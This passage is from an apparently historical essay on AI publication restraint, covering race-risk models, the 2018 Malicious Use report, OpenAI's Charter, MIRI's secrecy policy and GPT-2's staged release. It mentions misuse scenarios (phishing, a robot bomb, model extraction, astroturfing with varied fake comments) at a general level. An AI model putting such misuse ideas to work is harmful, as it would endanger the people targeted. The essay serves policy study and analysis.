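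The model has no variable for publishing code. If publishing brings the teams' capabilities closer together, it acts like a lower µ, and if it brings in new competitors, it raises n. Both changes usually increase the risk, as Bostrom's argument requires. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust, which would lower e. When capabilities are public, the risk for a given number of teams depends only on the ratio of e to µ, so halving both leaves it at 42% (first and last columns). In this case, sharing among a fixed set of teams increases the risk if it narrows their gaps proportionally more than it reduces their hostility, and we can't tell from the mathematics which effect is larger.

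### Where the argument can fail

In the original model the highest score always wins, so a tiny advantage is worth almost any risk. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a race between two states to build a military technology, and varied how "decisive" a small advantage is. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise it is safer, because a state that knows it is far behind has less reason to cut corners on safety.

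Early research is rarely decisive, since nobody is sure which approach will work. This supports Bostrom's view that openness does less harm early on. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production without giving proof, and the United States, believing itself far behind, hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik also made the Americans rush, though it was a public demonstration by a rival that was only slightly ahead. They chose these cases to fit the categories in their model, so the cases don't test it.

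A narrower gap between rivals is not always more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled states that can deploy a technology at once or wait until they know how to make it safer. Between moderately hostile rivals, the one behind holds back unless it catches up, as Bostrom's argument would suggest. Between very hostile rivals, a capable state that is slightly behind may risk deploying early, and catching up reduces the danger. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, found that a leader can sometimes prevent a race by sharing some discoveries with a laggard if the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. But this is a private bargain with a known rival, and publishing the same discoveries would give the laggard no reason to promise anything.

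Publishing may also do little to narrow the gap. Hibbard thought that the few institutions with enough computing power for human-level AI would pull further ahead by earning money and spending it on better AI. If so, a rival could read every paper and still fall behind. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Transparent AGI* (2016), doubted that secrecy could protect a lead for long. He granted that there was a reasonable case for secrecy if AGI depended on one simple trick and the group that knew it could be trusted. But he thought that if AGI took years of work on many components, a company's methods would leak as its staff changed jobs.

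The argument also assumes a leader far enough ahead to have something to lose. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, which readers were discussing by April 2017, Hoffman described DeepMind as having been the standout laboratory, with enough of a lead to take its time if it came close to something dangerous. He argued that OpenAI had given DeepMind a close competitor and, by publishing its results, was making it easier for others to join the race. Some readers replied that he was wrong about the field, since Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious research groups before OpenAI existed. One of them, Andrew Schreiber, thought DeepMind had done far more to start a race when AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol.

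These objections weaken Hoffman's example more than Bostrom's reasoning. If several laboratories were already level in 2017, DeepMind had no comfortable lead to lose through OpenAI's papers, and it would not have gained one if OpenAI had stopped publishing. But much of Hoffman's complaint was about OpenAI's existence, and a second laboratory that published nothing would still have been a rival. He also thought it more likely that neither laboratory was yet working on anything relevant to superintelligence, in which case he saw no danger in sharing the results.

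Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety reduces speed. In their score, c − s, each extra unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. Bostrom assumes something similar in his examples of the six-month pause and the slower AI. If safer systems were also more useful, or if researchers could finish most of the safety work in advance and share it, a narrow lead would matter much less. The steepness of the trade-off depends on the technology, and neither paper measures it.

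*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Pairs of people played a game in which a safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but increased the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The two main predictions failed: players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and those with a greater taste for risk did not play less safely. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players made more unsafe moves after their opponent had made one, and when they were falling behind.

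That fits only loosely with the idea that a lead allows more caution. The effect of position was statistically fragile, and Fernández Domingos and Han kept the competition equally strong throughout, so they could not test whether more competition causes more risk-taking. A setback also harmed only the player who took the risk, while Bostrom worried about disasters that harm everyone.

The argument has remained influential. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that racing increases risk but denies that each side is better off racing, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing itself encourages secrecy. A laboratory in 2017 had a more immediate problem, because Bostrom had given it a reason to stay open early and close later, but no way to tell when to switch. If it waited for its rivals to agree on the timing, it might already have published the research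 that mattered.

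## The first policies for holding AI research back, 2018

In February 2018 a group of 26 researchers suggested several ways for AI developers to hold back dangerous work. In April OpenAI announced that it expected to publish less, but it did not settle when a laboratory should start withholding research. In November a research institute in Berkeley avoided that question by stopping publication of most of its results right away.

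### Misuse within five years

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out of a workshop held in Oxford a year earlier. Many of its authors were academics at Oxford or Cambridge, and three worked at OpenAI. The report considered only deliberate harm, and only technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years. It called a "race to the bottom" on safety between competitors real and urgent, but left it for others to study. It therefore had to justify restraint without Bostrom's argument about a shrinking lead.

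"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" illustrated the threats with short invented stories. In one, an AI system uses the online profile of Jackie, who manages a building's security robot, to target her with an advertisement for a model train set. She opens the brochure, which infects her computer and steals her password. In another, an assassin buys the brand of cleaning robot that a German ministry uses and hides a bomb inside. The robot joins the ministry's own machines and sweeps floors until it recognises the finance minister. In a third, police confront a man at work because software has flagged his angry posts and his order of smoke bombs for a protest.

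Publishing less would help more in some of these cases than in others. A government that wants to watch its citizens can pay people to build the tools, and the authors conceded that well-funded attackers could steal code that developers kept secret. They were more hopeful that a mix of careful disclosure, better security and warnings to policymakers could stop less capable attackers. The less a developer releases, the more work these attackers have to do, but withholding also slows legitimate research.

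### The proposals on openness

The authors offered their ideas on openness as questions for further research, not as outright recommendations. One idea was to assess risks before publication. A researcher would ask what might happen if a new capability became widely available, then decide how much to release. The authors suggested starting with a few sensitive areas, such as computer security. They gave the example of Lyrebird, a company reportedly about to offer software for imitating a particular person's voice. Criminals could use it for fraud and disinformation, though security researchers could also use it to test defences.

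The paper described possible institutions that would delay publication of research until safeguards were ready, while preserving the researchers' claim to have been first. Breit's committee had offered physicists a similar arrangement in 1940. Breit knew to look for papers on fission, but the AI researchers had to ask whether anyone could tell in advance which capabilities were most open to abuse, and how their field would adopt such a system if no regulator required it.

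A second idea in the paper was "central access licensing", an early version of structured access, in which customers use a model without receiving it. The provider could limit the number of requests, which would make mass fraud more expensive, and could take legal action against customers who broke its terms. The paper described several weaknesses. An attacker might reconstruct the model by sending it many inputs and studying its outputs. Well-intentioned researchers would lose access to the technology too. The provider would also gain a lot of power, and some people at the workshop thought concentrated power was the biggest threat from AI. The arrangement would protect the public only while outsiders could not build an equivalent model, and cheaper computing would let more of them do so.

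The third idea was to share dangerous results only within a trusted group. Companies already exchanged information about cyberattacks through membership organizations, and AI developers might share results such as a system that automates hacking in the same way. Members would need good security and might have to let one another or an outside agency inspect them at random. If they concluded that wider release would do no harm, they would publish. Of the three ideas, this one came closest to a pact between laboratories and required the most trust. The authors asked how competitors could build that trust but did not propose an answer.

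They acknowledged that restricting publication would be hard, because other researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks and some would ignore whatever norms the field adopted. They also warned that a company might cite misuse as an excuse to protect its competitive position. They proposed that anyone who restricted publication give reasons in public, so that others could judge those reasons. This is a modest check, because a company can state a plausible danger without revealing enough for outsiders to assess it.

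### OpenAI's Charter

An OpenAI employee who had co-written the report later told Shevlane that on publication norms "talk is cheap" and that acting on them was harder. Some OpenAI staff had already been thinking about the risks of open publishing. On 9 April 2018, OpenAI released a Charter, a short statement of the principles it would follow on the way to AGI. According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI laboratory was publicly arguing at the time that safety might require less publishing.

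In the Charter, OpenAI said that it then published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This is close to Bostrom's advice on what to keep sharing near the end of a race.

When OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish in its launch statement of December 2015, it made no such forecast. The founders also wanted at that time to distribute AI itself widely, whereas the Charter promised "broadly distributed benefits", which a company can provide without giving anyone its models. Sutskever had drawn the same distinction in a private email in January 2016, so the Charter made public what at least some of the founders already believed.

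The mission statement in OpenAI's official filings changed in the same period. According to Fortune (2026), the statements for 2016 and 2017 included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The programmer Simon Willison compared the versions and found that the 2018 version no longer had this sentence. Bostrom's argument did not require deleting the whole sentence, since he had thought it generally good for developers to share their plans.

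The Charter's sentence about publishing is a prediction and commits OpenAI to very little. It does not specify which capabilities would be too dangerous to publish, who would decide, or whether OpenAI would explain its decisions, as the February report had recommended. In November Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, who co-wrote that report, said OpenAI was still in the early stages of putting the idea into practice. OpenAI cited the sentence the following February, when it withheld the full GPT-2.

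The Charter also expressed OpenAI's worry that a race in the last stage of AGI development could leave no time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and help. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

This pledge addresses Bostrom's problem more directly than secrecy does. A leader whose closest rival has stopped competing can spend longer on safety, whatever that rival has learned from its papers. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether another project was safe enough to deserve help, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". The Charter also committed OpenAI to working at the cutting edge of AI, so until the pledge's condition was met, it would be one of the rivals putting pressure on the leader.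 The principles OpenAI issued in 2026 do not include the pledge, according to *Their principles*, a hostile commentary on them.

### The institute that closed by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, worked mostly on the mathematics of making advanced AI do what its designers intend. In 2017 it began a new programme to find an alternative to the usual way of training AI models, which its researchers thought would produce systems too opaque to control. Nate Soares (2018), its executive director, announced in *2018 Update* that most of its work would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety. The risk assessments in the February report had the opposite default, under which researchers would publish a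 result unless they had a reason to withhold it.

Soares worried that ideas for controlling AI might also help people build it, and he used two branches of mathematics to explain why this was hard to predict. Interval arithmetic tracks the largest and smallest values a calculation could have after rounding. It makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster, so if MIRI's ideas were like that, it should spread them widely. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering methods that can. If MIRI's ideas were like probability theory, publishing them might lead to an uncontrollable AI sooner. It could take years to find out which kind a result was, and Soares thought this justified very long delays before publishing.

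He granted that this danger would be smaller if existing methods were close to producing AGI, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence anyone. His colleagues disagreed about how close AGI was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

The policy was also meant to help researchers think. Soares reported that he and others had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered. They said they could think more freely and brainstorm for longer at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new policy, researchers could tell their colleagues about an idea first and consider its dangers only if someone wanted to publish it. The evidence for this benefit was the researchers' own impressions, and they may have felt more productive at retreats for other reasons.

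Finally, Soares thought outsiders would lose little. He compared MIRI's half-formed ideas to the laboratory notes of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were of little use to most scientists until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. Explaining such ideas to a wide audience took time that MIRI could spend on research. Overall, he expected the policy to speed up MIRI's progress significantly.

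### What critics expected it to lose

Soares listed many of the objections himself. MIRI would find it harder to attract recruits and judge their ability, and it would get less criticism from scientists elsewhere. Donors would struggle to tell whether its work deserved support. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, and said they had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. MIRI could now accept them because money was less scarce and it was leaving outreach to others.

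Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *On MIRI's new research directions*, and readers there raised further drawbacks. Donald Hobson pointed out that many of the people who would make future breakthroughs were not yet researchers, and that they learned the subject and found out whether they were suited to it by reading what MIRI published. A doctoral student posting as TurnTrout dreaded spending a dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Ben Pace called the policy a very bad strategy for building a research field but thought it made sense for an institute that cared only about its own research. John Maxwell argued that several independent teams were unlikely to overlook the same flaw. This would partly make up for the duplicated work, but only if the teams eventually compared their results.

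Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI the first research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. A general policy of withholding research for safety rather than commercial reasons was new. Clark told Axios that the step was useful, if only because it would produce data on the effects of such a policy.

### How MIRI looked back on it

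In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", since neither he nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Progress had been too slow, and he was unsure whether they had carried out the project badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI (2024) dates the start of its retreat from alignment research to late 2020 and 2021. It has since turned to informing policymakers and the public, the kind of outreach it had left to others in 2018.

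Soares did not name secrecy among the possible causes. Outside critics are often good at finding flaws in a theory and might have found one here sooner, but nobody outside could check. MIRI also had no comparable project working in the open, so it could not measure the speed-up it had expected. For the same reason, Clark mostly did not get the useful data he had hoped for.

There is a little more evidence on the predicted drawbacks. MIRI continued to raise money in the first two years. By December 2020, it had received more than $6 million that year, including $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Smaller donors had a harder time. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one reader complained that the institute withheld too much for the public to judge it, and asked it to disclose at least the hours spent on secret projects and whether they were still running. Duncan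 Sabien, an employee giving a personal view, replied that people overestimated how much MIRI had withheld for safety. He said it did not publish full lists of its work mainly because it wanted donors who would fund unusual experiments without a detailed justification for each.

The institute had published much of its theoretical work on agents, which Sabien considered a clear success that had become basic to later discussions. He said an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced "(essentially) nothing". The contrast doesn't prove that openness works better, because only published ideas can influence a wider field and the later project had been unlikely to succeed.

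### Who decides, and who else must cooperate

| Document | Who decides what to withhold | Danger it addresses | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Researchers, perhaps with a new coordinating body | Deliberate misuse | Other developers who could build the same thing |
| OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI | Safety and security in general, with a separate pledge about racing | Nobody's to publish less; the other project's to carry out the pledge |
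| MIRI's policy | MIRI | Ideas that bring uncontrollable AI closer | Nobody's |

MIRI could withhold its research without coordinating with others because hardly anyone else was pursuing its ideas. Soares acknowledged that others might discover the same things independently, but a result that few people are looking for can stay private for a long time. OpenAI could not count on this because Google and many university groups worked on the same kinds of systems.

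MIRI's aim also differed from slowing a race in Bostrom's sense, because it wanted to avoid speeding up the whole field, not to protect anyone's lead. Its policy would have left the gap between OpenAI and DeepMind unchanged. A laboratory near the front could change how close the race was by publishing less, but neither OpenAI, in its Charter, nor MIRI, in its announcement, asked other laboratories to publish less.

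## OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2, February 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, and said it was withholding the full version. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had predicted in its Charter that it would publish less.

### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 is a language model, meaning it estimates how likely each possible next word is in a piece of text. To write, it repeatedly picks one of the more likely words and adds it to the text. The announcement, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters (another name for weights), trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To avoid junk, OpenAI took only pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and that other users had rated well. GPT-2 used essentially the same method as OpenAI's 2018 model, GPT, with more than ten times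 the parameters and text.

Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page. OpenAI's best-known sample begins with a human-written report that scientists have found English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued it with an account of an expedition by Dr. Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) opens with a machine-written news story in which Donald Trump accidentally fires a missile and Russia declares war.

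GPT-2 also made odd mistakes, such as giving the unicorns four horns and sometimes writing about fires burning under water. OpenAI estimated that the model produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones.

Researchers were also interested in how well GPT-2 did on tests it had not trained for. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, recalled five years later that it beat the previous best score on seven of eight such tests. It could answer questions, summarise and translate a little, though far less well than specialised systems. OpenAI expected these skills to improve with more data and computing power. Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 375* that when the team looked at GPT-2, they also saw all the successors that someone could build just by making it larger.

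### What OpenAI released and what it kept

OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes and released only the smallest.

| Item | What OpenAI did on 14 February 2019 |
|---|---|
| The result, with samples and test scores | Published |
| Technical paper | Published |
| Code for the model's structure and for generating text | Published |
| Weights of the smallest model (117 million parameters) | Published |
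| Weights of the 345-million, 762-million and 1.5-billion models | Withheld |
| Training code | Withheld |
| Training data | Withheld, but with a description of how to collect it |
| Use of the full model | Limited to OpenAI and a few journalists |

OpenAI later corrected the size of the smallest model to 124 million parameters. In the licence, OpenAI let people do almost anything with the software but asked them to use GPT-2 "responsibly" and to label its output. Shevlane doubts that this request was legally binding and knows of no attempt to enforce it.

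This hindered misuse more than it slowed a race, since a rival laboratory could read the paper and train its own model.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI said it was withholding the model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed four such applications: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, producing abusive or faked posts for social media, and producing spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). It called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the term from computer security.

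OpenAI admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". But it believed AI researchers would eventually have to settle publication norms in some areas, and hoped GPT-2 would give them a case to discuss. It knew that others could reproduce the model, but thought withholding it would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give everyone more time to talk about the consequences.

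In the announcement, OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, but not to release anything then. It introduced the term "staged release" only in May and published the full model in November.

### Who said "too dangerous to release"

The phrase people most often associate with GPT-2, "too dangerous to release", does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The press supplied it and attributed it to OpenAI. The day after the announcement, the Independent ran a story by Cockburn (2019) with the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. The World Economic Forum used a similar headline, *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release* (2019). Both headlines made uncertainty sound like a firm judgment.

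According to The Next Web, OpenAI later told journalists that it had not meant to suggest GPT-2 was known to be dangerous. It said it wasn't sure the model was safe and was more worried about text generators in general. In the same article, The Next Web partly blamed OpenAI for the confusion, because it had sent selected reporters an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such systems. A reader could easily conclude that the ethical concerns were a judgment on GPT-2 itself.

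### How OpenAI reached the decision

Shevlane interviewed several of the people involved and gave them pseudonyms. "Cameron", a senior member of OpenAI, told him the decision grew out of staff playing with the model during 2018. They began to ask whether they had built deepfakes for text, and people told Cameron not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. The public had worried about false stories on Facebook since the 2016 election, and GPT-2 wrote fluently about events that had never happened.

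The model improved as training went on. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Some of it was convincing on the first attempt. Cameron posted the samples on the company's chat system, and they alarmed colleagues.

Fear of misuse was one motive for withholding the model, but Cameron also called the decision "a symbolic thing", and "Robin", a second member of the policy team, described it similarly. They expected progress to speed up. Cameron argued that laboratories had to start changing their publication norms while the idea still seemed like a joke, or they would not be ready in five years, when it would matter.

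Competition with Google was one reason OpenAI moved quickly to announce GPT-2 and withhold the full model. In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about a related design, Transformer-XL, and mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting application. Cameron and others assumed that Google would release such a model in the usual way and say little about the risks. OpenAI wanted to be the first to describe the dangers, and it could hold back a new ability only while nobody else had published it.

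The interviewees gave these recollections between 2019 and 2021, when the decision was already famous and they had reason to present it as far-sighted. They could have given a more flattering account, but they admit that they were confused about the danger and partly wanted to make a gesture.

### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many researchers decided that OpenAI was advertising. Journalists had tried the full model before academics could and agreed to hold their stories until the same day. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," the researcher Matt Gardner wrote on Twitter. In 2019, OpenAI was also moving away from being a non-profit and trying to raise capital.

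Some critics added that OpenAI had little to advertise. Researchers often score language models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. One critic pointed out that on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 had lowered the record by only 0.8, from 18.3 to 17.5. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, responded in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in the online AI magazine The Gradient. He noted that GPT-2 had cut perplexity from 99 to 8.6 on LAMBADA, a test that requires a model to keep track of a long passage. LAMBADA is the better guide here because OpenAI was worried about a model that could stay on topic for a page.

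Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop the techniques behind such models. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) agreed that GPT-2 contained no real algorithmic advance, but thought academics were missing the point. Every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by it. He had warned about language models for some time, but the wider community took notice only when OpenAI showed what one could do.

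Shevlane explains that the suspicion was hard to avoid because a laboratory that calls its model dangerously capable is also claiming a scientific achievement, and academics already resented industrial laboratories for taking too much credit. OpenAI's private worries in 2018 suggest that its concern was real. But it also wanted attention, because it was trying to change the field's habits and withholding the model would not do that if nobody noticed.

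### What researchers lost

Later that month, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI was endangering the norm of open publication. Google had released its language model BERT in full less than six months earlier, and other researchers had already built extensively on it. EFF argued that private laboratories have commercial reasons to keep data and code secret, and that an open culture gives them a social reason to share. It warned that if OpenAI made secrecy respectable, the field might come to resemble "an arms race between corporate giants".

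Bostrom had argued nearly the opposite, that openness makes a race more dangerous by bringing rivals closer together. Both arguments could be right, since secrecy may protect a leader's advantage and also make its rivals less willing to cooperate. But Bostrom's argument gave little support to withholding GPT-2, because OpenAI had published the method.

Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford and an editor at The Gradient, made the scientific case for release in that publication's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He was willing to trust OpenAI's results because of its record of open work, but warned that less honest groups would exploit a custom of publishing claims that nobody could check. Zelikman replied that OpenAI could give the model to non-profit institutions under contract, for defined research projects. EFF similarly asked OpenAI to at least offer academics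 full access. The critics had a good case on this point, since OpenAI had found a way to show the model to reporters.

### How easily others could copy it

An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. Howard estimated that this would cost roughly $100,000. The original GPT had taken a month to train on 8 graphics processors (GPUs), and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 GPUs for a month. Amazon rented servers with 8 GPUs for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten would cost about $50,000. He doubled this to allow for trial and error. A group could instead buy a machine with 8 GPUs for about $20,000 and train the model over ten months.

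Withholding the weights would keep the full model from anyone without about $100,000 to spend, and delay everyone else by at least a couple of months. Howard welcomed the delay because he did not want AI researchers to think it acceptable to surprise the public with the equivalent of a zero-day, which in computer security is an attack that uses a flaw before anyone has had time to prepare. But he thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government trying to sway an election. Such a government could easily afford its own model, while ordinary researchers, who might build defences, could not. He ended by saying he didn't know whether OpenAI should release GPT-2.

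The objection that others will soon copy a model is strong against permanent secrecy but weak against a delay. Zelikman, who defended OpenAI, expected an equivalent model to exist within a few months and hoped that lawmakers would use the time. Zhang, who opposed OpenAI's decision, accepted that a short delay might sometimes be wise and asked OpenAI to name a date. Clark later calculated that training GPT-2 would cost about $500 in 2024, compared with a conservative estimate of $100,000 in 2019. He concluded that no developer can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years.

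### Alarm without evidence

OpenAI had published a list of possible harms but no study of how likely they were. EFF complained that this fell far short of a rigorous risk assessment, and that independent researchers could not do one without the model. It also rejected the comparison with responsible disclosure, because no company could fix fake news the way a software maker fixes a flaw. EFF added that OpenAI had set no date for publication, and that the danger would grow as powerful institutions built their own models.

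Zhang doubted that secrecy could reduce the danger. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but people who know that anyone can edit a photograph are harder to fool with one. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures because few people knew this was possible. Zhang therefore wanted as many people as possible to see what GPT-2 could do. He also thought its writing was too incoherent to be directly useful to criminals, but he softened this claim in his essay after Alec Radford, a GPT-2 researcher, pointed out that he had linked to the wrong set of samples.

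Zelikman answered that some abuses don't need coherent pages. In astroturfing, an organisation fakes public support by posting many comments under different names. Fake comments to the US communications regulator about internet rules had been detected because they were nearly identical, and GPT-2 could have varied each one. Zelikman also thought the comparison with Photoshop was weak, because people who learn to distrust pictures can still rely on words but have little to fall back on if they stop trusting words.

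Astroturfing was a plausible danger, but neither OpenAI nor Zelikman had tested how well GPT-2 would do it. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Could ‘fake text’ be the next global political threat?* (2019), Yochai Benkler of Harvard says that making text easier to produce would have little effect on most disinformation, because the most damaging false stories come from extremists and trolls who know how to stir up deep hatred.

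Clark later conceded much of this. He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly with far better models released much later, and that the effects had so far been smaller than OpenAI expected. The team had imagined what an evil version of OpenAI would do, but few groups had comparable skills. Misuse spread once anyone could use the tools without training. He also thought OpenAI should have run an experiment for each danger it named.

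### A rehearsal for stronger systems

OpenAI's defenders could support withholding the full model without believing that GPT-2 was very dangerous. Zelikman called it a good "toy example" because researchers could practise on a case with limited consequences and develop some expectations and guidelines before a harder one came along. Cameron reasoned the same way inside OpenAI, and the argument still holds even though GPT-2 turned out to do little harm.

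A trial run of publication restraint is useful only if others take part. EFF wanted researchers from universities and companies to agree on how to make publication decisions before any laboratory acted alone, whereas OpenAI acted first and invited discussion afterwards. If OpenAI had waited for agreement, Google might have published first. But because OpenAI acted alone, many researchers first encountered publication restraint as something imposed on them, and Clark came to believe that some copied the model partly to prove OpenAI wrong.

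OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) attributes the company's caution over GPT-2 to its earlier belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to practise for the leap is to treat current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, who had helped decide how to release GPT-2 and had since left OpenAI, denied that any of the caution rested on that belief. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports Brundage's concern that OpenAI was now demanding overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back.

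Shevlane's interviews, recorded years before this quarrel, mostly support Brundage. The staff were practising for stronger systems, as OpenAI says, but Cameron argued for starting early because progress was fast and getting faster, and that argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap. The staff also worried about fake news from GPT-2 itself.

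## The staged release and what it found, February to November 2019

In May 2019, three months after withholding the full GPT-2, OpenAI announced that it would publish the larger versions in steps. Larger versions wrote more coherently than smaller ones, so each release could preview the next.

### Four releases in nine months

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full size | What OpenAI published with it |
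|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, samples, and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | A large collection of texts written by all four sizes, part of the training data, and a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the first six months, and a template agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | A better detector, and a "model card" describing the model's known problems |

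The collection of texts let outsiders examine the full model's writing six months before they could run it. It held about 250,000 texts for each model size under each of two settings, about two million in total. The model could choose any next word under the first setting, but only from the most likely ones under the second, called top-k truncation.

OpenAI's announcements never specified what finding would stop the next release. In May it listed the factors it had weighed, including how easily each model size produced coherent text, how much human help this took, how soon others would publish something similar, and what signs of abuse had appeared. It thought the 355-million-parameter model was much less risky than the full one and already within reach of many groups. In August OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months. It said that a partner's findings or malicious use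 of the 774-million-parameter model could change this, but not how serious either would have to be.

Evidence of abuse could only have stopped the next release, since nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Releasing the smaller models could also expose only the abuses those models were good enough to support. If criminals needed text of a quality that only the full model could produce, the absence of abuse in the first three stages would not have shown whether they would misuse the full model.

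### The research partners

OpenAI started with very little evidence. Cameron told Shevlane that in April 2019 a colleague "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about release.

In May OpenAI offered to share the two largest versions with outside researchers, and by August it had named four partners:

- Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people.
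- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies, through its centre on terrorism and extremism, studied how extremists might use GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias in the model's writing.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can still recognise GPT-2's text after someone has fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of texts.

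OpenAI had to approve each project. Partners received the model under a non-commercial agreement, used it through a secure interface, or both. They could not pass it on or use it for anything outside the agreed project.

Some researchers found the terms too narrow to be useful. Rowan Zellers, whose group at the University of Washington had applied, told Shevlane that OpenAI offered them only a demonstration of the second- or third-largest model. They would not get the weights and could not change how the model chose its words. This ruled out their planned work on hard-to-detect text, because text generated by top-k sampling is easy to detect when none of its words are very surprising. The group built its own model instead.

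Shevlane argues that this narrow access weakened the staged release, since researchers who could not study GPT-2 had a reason to replicate it. Robin, of the policy team, told him that one reason to look beyond AI researchers was that none of them had any idea how someone might use GPT-2 to topple governments in East Africa, while disinformation experts did. That justifies working with Cornell and Middlebury, but not giving so little access to people who worked on detection, where Robin agreed that AI researchers could help a lot. Broader access would have increased the risk of a leak, though, and OpenAI had few staff to vet applicants.

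### Whether readers believed it

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell asked people whether news articles were credible. In one cohort, 72% said GPT-2's articles were, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI said in the post releasing the 774-million-parameter model that this and similar research made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

The comparison favors GPT-2, because a person had generated the samples and selected some of them to show to readers. Kreps and McCain did this to imitate a real disinformation campaign, in which a propagandist would certainly throw away the bad samples. But this means the result measures what a person and a program can do together, and it is little evidence of how much work the program saves. OpenAI's fear of cheap, mass-produced fake news depended on that saving.

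For the November release, the Cornell researchers produced the text automatically, so nobody picked out the best samples. They also asked for a credibility score out of 10. OpenAI reported an average of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. Each model is about twice the size of the one before, but the first doubling added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI concluded that the full model was barely more convincing than the one it had already released, which made it more inclined to release the full model.

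That reasoning depends on the starting point. OpenAI had taken the larger step in August, and a developer that always compares its next model with its last release may find every step small and still end up far from where it began. OpenAI also gave no score for real news on the new scale, so readers can't judge from the averages how close GPT-2, without a person's help, had come to human journalists. Credibility ratings also don't measure whether a reader would share a false story or change their vote because of it.

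### Whether software could detect it

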